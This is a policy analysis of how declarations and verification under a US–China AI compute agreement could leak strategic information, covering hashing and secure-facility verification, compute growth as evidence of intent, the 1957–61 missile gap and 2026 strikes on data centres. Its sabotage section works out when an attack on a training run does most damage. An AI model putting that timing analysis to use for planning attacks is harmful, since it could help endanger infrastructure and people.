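Old declarations also become more useful as they accumulate. Once a developer has released a model, the date its training ended is of little use on its own. But a rival with several years of declarations can compare these dates with release dates to see how long the developer usually takes to release a model after training. If the delay had always been between 60 and 90 days, a run ending in mid-October would point to a release between mid-December and mid-January.

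Future AI systems could extract more from the same stored data, but a short list of dates and sizes limits how much they could find. Detailed technical records are riskier. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that could be added quickly to existing data centres. The equipment's records could identify every pass of data through a model, the hardware that ran it and the time. In this design the monitored country keeps the readable data, so the rival would not build up an archive of it.

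### How much outsiders know already

Release patterns are public, but they reveal the end of a run only afterward. They also provide little information about failed runs or models that a company keeps for its own use.

Companies announce some priorities publicly. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they will fully automate AI research and development by 2028, IFP reports. A Chinese analyst can learn from this what the two companies care about, but not when either will start its next large training run. Public claims are also hard to check. *From Claim to Check* audited 61 claims from 12 model developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them, or about 13, from the information released with them. The others were often ambiguous, described the method incompletely or depended on material outsiders could not see. A rival would therefore learn something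 from a verified declaration even if the company had already announced the same fact.

A data centre's opening date is the earliest a training run could begin there, and outsiders can sometimes work it out to within weeks, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. But an opening doesn't show what the chips will be used for, and some large sites, such as the one DeepSeek plans in Inner Mongolia, are meant for inference.

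Technical methods can be more public than schedules. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's report on its V4 model describes in detail the low-level software that makes its chips give exactly reproducible results. An American engineer can learn from the report how DeepSeek solved this problem, but not when DeepSeek will begin training V5. Most of what a rival newly learns from a run declaration is therefore about the future.

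IFP argues more broadly that disclosure would do little harm. It thinks leading American and Chinese firms probably already understand industry-level technical metrics, such as how capability rises with compute and how best to divide compute between the stages of training, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. IFP points out that openness was once normal, as when OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, data and training method in 2020 and Google published detailed results on scaling in 2022. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies don't know about.

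Other parts of the same report weaken this argument. IFP states that people outside AI companies still poorly understand how capability improves as developers use more reinforcement learning. It also says that companies voluntarily disclose little or nothing about how they actually divide their compute. These statements are compatible with the argument if the leading firms all know the same things and everyone else doesn't. But IFP offers little evidence that Chinese firms know as much as American ones, and much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, where the least has been published.

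The argument also concerns the industry as a whole, whereas a run declaration describes one company's next project. For company-level information, IFP argues instead that the public interest in disclosure outweighs commercial sensitivity. It does not claim that rivals already have the information. It also recommends that American intelligence agencies collect more from Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads and computer systems, partly for warning of dangerous developments. That recommendation would make little sense if Chinese companies' plans were already well known.

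### Why use declarations are more sensitive

Baker and colleagues judge declarations of use to be much more sensitive than declarations of ownership, because they expect a use declaration to contain model weights, training data, records of how people use the model, training code and intermediate computational results. Weights and algorithms are an AI laboratory's most valuable property. A competitor that obtained them could use them immediately, whereas a list of data centres would not help it build a better model.

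A rival could use that list to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. They add that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the danger.

Their comparison doesn't apply directly to a form that asks only for sizes and dates, because it contains no weights or code. A list of sites is more dangerous to disclose than a bare schedule if a government worries mainly about attack. If it worries about losing a race, the schedule is probably more sensitive, since sites are often visible from space and future runs aren't.

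The distinction is hard to maintain once someone has to check the declaration. To confirm that a run used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and not twice as much, a verifier may need to repeat parts of the training, which requires some of the weights, data and code. Checking even a modest declaration can therefore require access to very sensitive material. Baker and colleagues propose that developers submit this material only through technology that keeps it confidential.

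### Reporting later or in less detail

A government could ask to report less or to report later. Both requests conflict with the purpose of an agreement like Daley's, which relies on the reported schedule to warn rivals. The table shows how many days before the end of training a rival would learn of each run in the earlier example.

| Rule | 500,000 H100e (290 days) | Two million H100e (72 days) |
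|---|---|---|
| Declare 30 days before the start | 320 | 102 |
| Declare on the day training starts | 290 | 72 |
| Declare 90 days after the start | 200 | None: 18 days late |
| Declare when the run is half complete | 145 | 36 |
| Inspect every 160 days, with no declaration (worst case) | 130 | None: 88 days late |
| Secretariat alerts governments 60 days before the end | 60 | 60 |
| Certify compliance after the run | None | None |

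A fixed delay works badly because the length of a run depends on the number of chips. A ninety-day delay would give governments more than six months' warning of the slower run, but for the faster one they would get only what Daley calls "information, not a warning". A delay set as a share of the run's length would avoid this if the developer kept to its stated schedule. Runs of any given size also get shorter as countries get more chips, so negotiators would have to revisit a fixed delay that was safe when they signed.

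*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says governments could carry out physical inspections now, but that these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The 160-day interval in the table is based on the frequency of nuclear inspections. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), an arms control research centre in Sweden, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. At that rate, a developer with two million H100e could begin and finish a run between visits.

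A developer might report a range instead of an exact size, such as 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. On 500,000 H100e, a run in that range would take between 58 and 580 days. The rival could no longer calculate a useful end date, but a cautious government would plan for 58 days and might start an emergency response more than seven months too early. An exact figure would have been less alarming. The range also narrows as the run continues. If the run is still going after 200 days, the rival knows that it has already used about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

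Rounding the dates has a smaller drawback. If developers reported only the quarter in which a run would end, governments would still know roughly how long they had. A rival would find it harder to match the declaration to hiring, power use or a particular building, though the earlier example shows it might sometimes succeed.

The parties could give exact figures to a joint secretariat, which would pass on only what governments need. For a warning agreement, that might be a single notice that a run above the threshold will end in 60 days, with no mention of the developer, site, size or start date. Compared with a declaration made a month before the start, this would give governments up to 260 fewer days of warning, but it would also leave a rival that much less time to interfere before the model was ready.

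By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues creates a joint technical body that must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, so that each can make its own assessment. Full sharing suits their agreement better than it would suit Daley's, because their ban on large runs would leave no frontier schedules to protect and the main concern would be secret violations.

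A filtering body also has to be trustworthy. The IAEA's rules require it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", but the CIA's reported use of inspectors in Iraq shows why a government might not rely on such a promise. Baker and colleagues think states may find it easier to trust a third party than a rival's inspectors, but note that a third party could take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence resources. One compromise they mention is a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries to carry out interviews.

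*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, finds that in past treaties the type of inspection depended mainly on whether the agreement had two parties or many, and that international bodies played a disproportionate role between adversaries. It nevertheless recommends starting with government oversight of laboratories while preparing institutions for a wider agreement. A US–China secretariat would be unusual because its only two members would be the main rivals.

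Daley fears that restrictions on data could make agreement harder. If one side reports less to protect its secrets, the other doubts its compliance more and asks for more access, which increases the first side's fear of spying. Better analysis helps detect violations, but it can also make this problem worse because it makes every piece of data more revealing.

### Proofs that disclose only compliance

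Technical researchers hope to avoid this problem by letting a verifier check a claim without seeing the evidence for it, much as the INF inspectors identified a banned missile without learning how the permitted one worked. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the engineering firm Amodo, calls the general approach "structured transparency". The parties agree on a few narrow claims, such as that certain chips are doing only inference, and developers withhold everything else, including model weights and customer data.

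One method is to check declarations inside a computer cluster that both sides have secured. Baker and colleagues describe facilities that take in a lot of secret material but let out very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Limiting the output matters because the verifier could design tests to extract secrets, and the developer may not be allowed to see those tests. Human inspectors could investigate more flexibly, but they would need to see intermediate results, and each result would carry some information out of the facility.

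Another method separates recording from disclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the first step below, and MIRI's system overview describes a similar procedure through to the end:

1. Devices on a data centre's network connections compute a hash of the traffic and record the time. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can practically recover the data.
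2. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the monitored country keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the records at random. The country must supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the data against what the country declared and releases an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

How much warning this gives depends on how often the verifier checks records. Suppose the system covers 2.8 million H100e, the verifier opens ten random records a week, and the check always detects undeclared training. A secret run on 500,000 H100e would appear in about 18% of the records, giving the verifier an 86% chance of finding it in the first week. If the run used only 50,000 H100e, the chance would be 17% a week, and the verifier would need about 13 weeks to reach 90%. In that time the cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than enough for a run the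 size of DeepSeek-R1's. Opening a hundred records a week would cut the 13 weeks to about nine days.

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less. It mathematically convinces a verifier that a statement is true, for example that a run stayed below a threshold, without revealing anything else. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, concludes that current proof systems remain costly and difficult to use for routine training of large models. Faster computers may not remove all the limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier results showing that, for some kinds of computation, there are fundamental restrictions on short, quick proofs even when privacy isn't required. For the proofs to provide warning, developers would also have to produce them during training.

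None of these methods can rule out other leaks. Secure hardware can confirm that a particular program ran, but as *Privacy Foundations* points out, this doesn't show that the program enforced the right disclosure rules. Testers can show that a system leaks by finding a successful attack, but if they find none, a stronger attack may still exist.

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He thinks it demonstrates a method but doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could protect its secrets from a hostile state. He wants designers to test what a system reveals under repeated queries and in combination with other data, limit how long anyone keeps the results, and let the inspected country audit what happened to its information.

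Repeated questions can reveal timing even when every answer is a single word. Suppose a site receives a weekly certificate confirming that it does only inference. If the operator doesn't apply for one in the first week of May, a rival can infer that training has probably begun, and can date the start to within a week. A certificate that covered both inference and training that is permitted would hide the change, but governments would then get no warning of the run.

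## Growth rates as evidence of intentions

A country's compute stock limits what it could do with AI. A rival can see how fast that stock grows, but it can't directly observe what the government plans to do. Fast growth is weak evidence of those plans, because a commercial boom also produces it. Even so, if China's chip stock doubled in a year, some American officials would conclude that the Chinese government had decided to race for a decisive lead or was preparing for a conflict.

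### Signals and indices

In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo sorts governments into three types by their intentions. An expansionist government is determined to extend its power abroad. An opportunistic one would like more power but pursues it only when it would lose little by doing so, and a status quo power wants to keep its relative position. Any of the three might buy AI chips quickly, and a status quo power might do so to keep up with a rival that was buying them.

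Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises how Jervis, a scholar of international politics, distinguished two kinds of evidence about intentions. A signal is something a government says or does to influence what others believe, such as a minister's promise that AI will serve only peaceful purposes, and it may take little effort or money. An index is behaviour that is too difficult to fake, either because of the resources faking it would take or because the behaviour is deeply rooted in how the country works.

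Compute growth is mostly an index, because it is hard to fake. Satellite images would show that a fake gigawatt data centre had no cooling equipment or substation. But growth is good evidence only that somebody has committed a lot of money to computing, not of why. Company announcements and chip roadmaps are closer to signals, since they are easy to produce and companies use them to impress customers and investors. A compute declaration also starts as a signal, but becomes more like an index if inspectors check it.

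Observers can misread costly actions too. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives the example of a government that evacuates civilians as a precaution and so appears to be preparing for war. A country that moved its chips to protected sites because it feared an attack could give the same impression.

Jervis also found that leaders tend to overestimate how much of the harm an opponent causes is intentional, and to underestimate how much the opponent is reacting to them. American officials could make this mistake about Huawei's AI chips. China's effort to make its own chips is partly a response to American export controls, but the officials might see it only as ambition.

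### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which do more computing per watt. A company that kept its power supply fixed and always installed the newest chips would still increase its computing capacity by roughly 40% a year.

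The seven-month figure is uncertain because it is based on only ten past records. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely margins of error, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which means doubling every five to ten months. A rival could not tell from such data whether growth had recently sped up by 25%.

The record for the largest site also rises unevenly. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July and that no much larger site would open until the second half of 2027. Sites with 2 million and 3.5 million H100e would then open about six weeks apart. Epoch AI's timelines for both sites begin in the first half of 2025, so the sudden growth would reflect decisions companies had made years earlier. An observer who looked only at the growth rate would instead see more than a year of restraint followed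 by a rush to build.

All of these record-holding sites are in the United States, where spending has also risen quickly. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. In June, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to invest more by the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies that expected large profits and could borrow might do this without government encouragement, though a Chinese analyst might doubt it.

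For China, the best available measure of growth is chip production. Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's sales:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Growth | 88% | 31% |
| Computing power of 2026 chips | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e |

Huawei's growth rates make it appear to be racing, but Nvidia's 2026 chips have about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's. A small producer can grow quickly and still fall further behind a much larger one.

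Huawei's growth also depends on supplies that may not last. About 510,000 of its 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei's output stalled in 2027, a memory shortage would be a more likely explanation than deliberate restraint by the Chinese government.

Imports are harder to interpret. Zakaria's estimate of about 900,000 H100e of legal and smuggled imports is a total over several years, so it doesn't give a current rate. Bessent attributed China's few orders for Nvidia's H200 to its efforts to build its own chips, but the low orders could also reflect weak demand or a good supply of smuggled chips. The United States imports most of its AI chips too, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them for Nvidia, and those imports mainly reflect cloud companies' orders.

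### How much of this is public

Rivals can already get most of these figures without an agreement. Epoch AI publishes its site estimates, and large American companies report their capital spending every quarter. Customs offices publish monthly trade figures, although their categories mix AI servers with other computers. For Huawei, analysts combine its published roadmap with press reports and estimates of memory supply. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is close to the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

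Outsiders can also measure growth more accurately than the total stock, as long as their percentage error stays constant. If analysts miss 30% of China's chips every year, their total is too low but their growth rate is correct. The growth rate becomes inaccurate if the missing share changes, for example because smuggling increases. China would therefore learn little about American growth from regular declarations, while the United States would learn more about China's.

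### Testing the inference with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10% chance that a military push is driving China's build-up and a 90% chance that the cause is a commercial boom. The official then learns that compute is growing fast. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

- A military push would produce fast growth with probability 0.8.
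- A commercial boom would produce it with probability 0.6.

The new probability of a military push is:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 13%

The official should be only slightly more suspicious than before, because both explanations predict fast growth.

Now suppose the official learns instead that the growth is at a site run by the military. A military push would produce this with probability 0.5 and a commercial boom with probability 0.05:

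(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.05 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 53%

The military-run site is much stronger evidence because a push is ten times as likely as a boom to produce one, but only 1.33 times as likely to produce fast growth. The official would need eight independent observations of fast growth to have equally strong evidence. Even eight years of fast growth would be weaker evidence, because annual figures aren't independent. A boom that is fast one year will probably be fast the next.

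The result also depends on what the official believed beforehand.

| Suspicion beforehand | After fast growth | After slow growth | After growth at a military-run site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 13% | 5% | 53% |
| 50% | 57% | 33% | 91% |

With these numbers, slow growth is stronger evidence than fast growth. It lowers a suspected 10% chance of a military push to 5%, because such a push would rarely produce slow growth.

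The probabilities are judgements about the rival's economy and armed forces. If the official thought that a boom would produce such fast growth only 20% of the time, suspicion would rise from 10% to 31%. The military-run site would be weaker evidence if armed forces often used large data centres for logistics and paperwork. If the chance of seeing one during a boom were 25% instead of 5%, suspicion would rise only to 18%.

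Real officials may not revise their beliefs this way. Yarhi-Milo studied British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The cases best fitted a theory in which intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons inventories, while leaders give more weight to their own expectations and vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. The theory also predicts that officials who already distrust a rival will explain away reassuring behaviour as deception or economic self-interest. Such officials could dismiss a slowdown in Chinese compute growth as the result of a chip shortage, which would sometimes be the correct explanation.

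### Ownership and departures from a plan

A large military-run site would stand out partly because companies own most known AI computing power. Their share of the compute in one dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*. The dataset can't include undiscovered sites, so the true government share may be larger.

A defence ministry could also use a commercial data centre it doesn't own, as Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. A declaration that listed owners but not customers would not show the change.

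Sudden departures from a declared plan can also be strong evidence, but a rival can recognise them only if it has a plan to compare with. Suppose a company declares that it will add 200,000 H100e for inference to a site by June. If the chips arrive in September, the rival learns little, because Epoch AI expects data centre projects to run late more often than early. If the company instead adds 400,000 without notice and stops serving customers from the site, a commercial boom is a much less convincing explanation.

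Companies change their plans for ordinary reasons, such as a cancelled order or a new customer. An agreement could allow for this by requiring companies to report changes promptly. An unreported change would then be more suspicious than a reported one of the same size.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use as early as mid-1960. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints a declassified CIA history that compares a lower estimate, from February 1960, with what analysts eventually established.

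| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers projected by most agencies | Launchers projected by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The US Air Force began overestimating the Soviet bomber fleet in July 1955, after American attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bison bombers at an air display. The Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed, that the factory making them would become more efficient, and that a second factory would open. Its projections reached 500 bombers or more, roughly the number that American studies suggested the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States. CIA economists later worked out from the aircraft's tail numbers that the factory was making bombers in batches of five instead of ten.

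In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts then replaced bombers with missiles in their projections and kept the figure of 500. The reasoning was circular. They assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces, calculated how many weapons this would take, and projected enough growth to reach that number. The projected growth then seemed to confirm the aim they had assumed.

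In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that analysts were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. This lowered the projections, but the intentions were largely guesswork too. Most agencies thought Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if necessary. The Air Force thought they wanted decisive superiority, so by August 1960 it projected 700 missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy, which had access to the same evidence, projected 200. Each service also had a budget to defend, and a larger Soviet force would justify spending more on American bombers and missiles, leaving less for the Army and Navy.

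The analysts knew that their evidence was poor. CIA (1961) acknowledged in a June estimate that bomber numbers rested on good production data, whereas missile numbers depended much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking. An estimate reproduced in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* called its figures for later years "highly tentative", partly because Soviet plans would depend on what the United States built. In a February 1961 draft briefing included in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but they gave them because the threat was too important to leave out.

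Missile tests provided better evidence, but analysts still misjudged Soviet deployment plans. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to complete 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959. By August it had completed only 25, and the panel correctly concluded that this was not a crash programme. Because testing continued, analysts still expected the Soviet Union to deploy the missile widely. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles, which were large and hard to handle, while they developed better ones.

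Analysts also struggled to interpret a lack of evidence. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. But U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, and missiles could have been there. Bayes' rule shows why coverage mattered. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a large force exists. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding it, finding nothing should lower the analyst's confidence to 76%. If the search had a 95% chance, confidence should fall to 17%.

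Satellites made the search much more thorough. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By the summer of 1961, further missions had shown that many suspected sites were not missile bases or were still in early construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, had reported that spring that Premier Nikita Khrushchev's claims about missiles were a bluff. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

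The photographs let analysts count launchers instead of deriving a number from assumed intentions. Newer missiles were on the way, and Penkovsky warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many, so an observer who took the low count as a sign of restraint or peaceful intentions would also have been wrong.

A verified count of China's chips could correct the same kind of circular reasoning. Public estimates of the compute available to China range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, so an official who believes that China is racing can choose the highest figure and treat it as confirmation. A verified count would prevent that, but it would reveal less about intentions than a count of missile launchers, because chips that can serve an army can also run a shopping website, whereas launchers have only a military use.

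## Which disclosures could decide a conflict

Monitoring data would be decisive only if the rival couldn't have got it without the agreement, it let the rival take some action, and the action worked. The first two conditions, that the information is new and that it changes what the rival does, draw on Coe and Vaynman's model. The third needs a separate check because a well-informed attack can still fail.

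### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The most obvious use for a list of data centres is to choose targets for attack, and armed forces in two wars have attacked data centres this year. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls Iran's drone strikes in March the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that Ukraine hit five Russian data centres in eleven days in October, shortly after Russia had struck data centres in Ukraine.

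| Date | Attacker | Site | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iran | Two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain | Long outages, some permanent loss of data |
| About a month later | Iran | Oracle, Dubai | Damage |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial damage |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
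| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) | Extent of damage not public |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Extent of damage not public |

Data centres are easy to damage. The Associated Press report describes them as more vulnerable than oil refineries, because even a drone carrying a small explosive load can do lasting harm to the power and cooling equipment. Yandex, Russia's leading technology company, had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but within four days it lost the use of two and part of a third. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months after the Iranian strikes, Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the UAE.

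It is less clear how much computing power the attacks destroyed. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which train its language models. A week after the first strike, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three machines and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reported that Yandex said on 26 October that none was damaged and that it had moved them to other sites. Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, but even by its own account the machines were not yet back online, so the two at Sasovo had been out of use for at least 18 days.

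The Gulf strikes also did less harm to Amazon's customers than to its buildings. Haranas reports that most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. An attack on a data centre removes capacity for months, but it destroys the work stored there only if no copy exists elsewhere.

Iran and Ukraine found all these sites without a declaration. The United States and China could also find each other's sites without one, since commercial satellite images already show most of the largest. A list of locations would enable an action that often works, but it would therefore add little new information.

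Updates to the list are more dangerous. Yandex has said only that its supercomputers are now in different places, which are more secure according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), so Ukraine would have to find them again. If Russia belonged to an agreement that required prompt reports of transfers, it would have to tell Ukraine, directly or through a secretariat, where they had gone. A country at war would probably stop reporting, just as states in Coe and Vaynman's model can shut out monitors. But it might have moved chips to safer places during the crisis before the war, while it was still reporting.

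### The comparison with nuclear bases

Baker and colleagues' comparison with nuclear weapon bases supports their case in one respect. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their bases' locations, each had been photographing the other's bases for years, so the lists revealed few new targets. The same is largely true of big data centres.

In other respects, nuclear forces were much better able to survive disclosure. Each superpower had hundreds of underground missile silos reinforced with concrete. Submarines left their declared bases and hid at sea, and no treaty required either side to report where they went. An attacker with a perfect list of bases would still have faced retaliation from surviving weapons.

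Data centres are fewer and can't be hidden. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's data hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Baker and colleagues suggest shielding them, but concrete can cover the chips more easily than the cooling equipment, which has to release heat outside. Substations and power lines are exposed too. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two researchers at the US Naval War College, adds that attackers can target the local power, water and data connections instead of the building.

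The other protection that Baker and colleagues mention is deterrence, since the country that owns a data centre can retaliate if it is attacked. Modern War Institute judges that their location gives sites inside the United States and China some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Neither Iran nor Ukraine had to attack the territory of a nuclear power that it wasn't already fighting. The evidence from 2026 therefore shows that data centres are vulnerable once a war has begun, but gives much less indication of whether a rival would start a war by striking one.

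Sites in third countries have less of this protection. Modern War Institute names Johor in Malaysia, where American and Chinese companies both have data centres, as a possible flashpoint. It finds a direct Chinese attack there hard to imagine but thinks China could press Malaysia to deny American firms access. The United States could try something similar, or simply order American cloud companies to stop serving Chinese customers. A declaration of rented compute would help American officials do this, and would give them new information, since cloud companies have refused to say how much Chinese firms rent. Because China could lose this compute without a military attack, the rental figures are more sensitive than the addresses of its data centres at home.

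The share of a country's compute at one site also limits what an attack can achieve. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100e, about 4.5% of the 1.8 million that Zakaria estimates are in China. Destroying ten sites of that size would remove 45% of the total, but would require a large air campaign deep inside a nuclear-armed country. An attacker who only wanted to stop one training run could target just the site or sites running it.

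### Sabotaging a training run

Some analysts expect governments to attack AI projects in peacetime. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tried to gain sole control of a dominant AI system, its rivals would sabotage the project, and expecting this should discourage states from trying. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

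*The Manhattan Trap* uses similar reasoning but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. If artificial superintelligence (ASI) would let its owner defeat a nuclear power's deterrent, a rival would see an ASI project as a threat to its existence. The rival would have to act before the project finished, because afterwards it could not defend itself. It might therefore risk a limited war, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. The paper cites a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such games show what players find plausible under the designers' rules, which is weak evidence of what governments would do.

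A run declaration doesn't tell a saboteur the best time to strike, because that depends on when the developer last saved a copy of the model. Developers regularly save copies during training so that they can resume after a fault. A full copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly 16 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send to another site in under four hours.

In the earlier example, a run needs 290 days on 500,000 H100e. If an attack destroys that cluster, the developer might continue on a spare one with 200,000 H100e, which is 2.5 times slower. The table shows how many days this would delay the finished model, ignoring setup time.

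| Day of the attack | Delay if a recent copy survives elsewhere | Delay if no copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 435 | 435 |
| 100 | 285 | 535 |
| 200 | 135 | 635 |
| 280 | 15 | 715 |

An attack near the end of a training run does the most damage if no copy of the partly trained model survives, but achieves almost nothing if one does. With a surviving copy, a rival three months behind would have to strike by about day 230 to draw level. Any developer worried about sabotage would keep a copy elsewhere, since doing so is cheap. The start date, and any notice given before it, would then be more useful to an attacker than the finish date. A country with a spare cluster as large as the original would lose only the time needed to restart, whenever the attack came.

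According to both documents, a rival would probably discover a very large project without a declaration. *The Manhattan Trap* lists energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements as ways to detect one. These would show that a project existed, but they might not show which of several large sites it was using, and outsiders often don't know which developer rents a site. A declaration that linked a training run to a specific building would give the rival this information.

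A schedule is less useful for covert sabotage by computer, because it doesn't help anyone break into a network, and a saboteur who has already broken in can probably read the developer's own schedule there. Later declarations would still help by showing whether the sabotage had worked. If a declaration showed that a run planned for 290 days had stopped after 70, or was taking much longer than planned, the saboteur could decide whether to stop or try again. Physical attackers also need to know whether their attacks worked. Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte have disclosed little about their damage, according to the Associated Press report, and outside estimates of the harm to Yandex's supercomputers differed from the company's account by years. A verified figure for the compute remaining at each site would end that uncertainty.

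Critics of MAIM doubt that sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised concerns about the comparison in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on its own judgement of a project's importance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals may not be able to observe enough to make that judgement. If they watch chips and data centres, they could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one.

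A declaration of run size and dates would correct only some of these errors. A rival would learn that a large run was under way, but not whether the model could do anything new.

### Why the lead has to be large and lasting

Even a perfectly timed attack is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise suffer a great loss. Let q be the chance that the run would give the other side a decisive lead, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, L the loss from such a lead, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense if:

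q × s × L > C

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose L is 100 and C is 20.

| What the attacker knows | Chance of success (s) | How likely a decisive lead must be (q) |
|---|---|---|
| That a run is under way, but not where | 10% | An attack is never worthwhile |
| The site | 50% | More than 40% |
| The site and the exact schedule | 60% | More than 33% |

Learning the site makes an attack possible in a wide range of cases. Learning the schedule as well changes the decision only if the attacker thinks the chance of a decisive lead is between 33% and 40%. If the lead were so brief that L was only 15, no information about the run could justify an attack that costs 20.

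*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a lead would be decisive only if AI brought a sudden leap in military power large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals would see the danger early and could interfere long before the lead became decisive. They could also keep up, because the technology would spread across borders.

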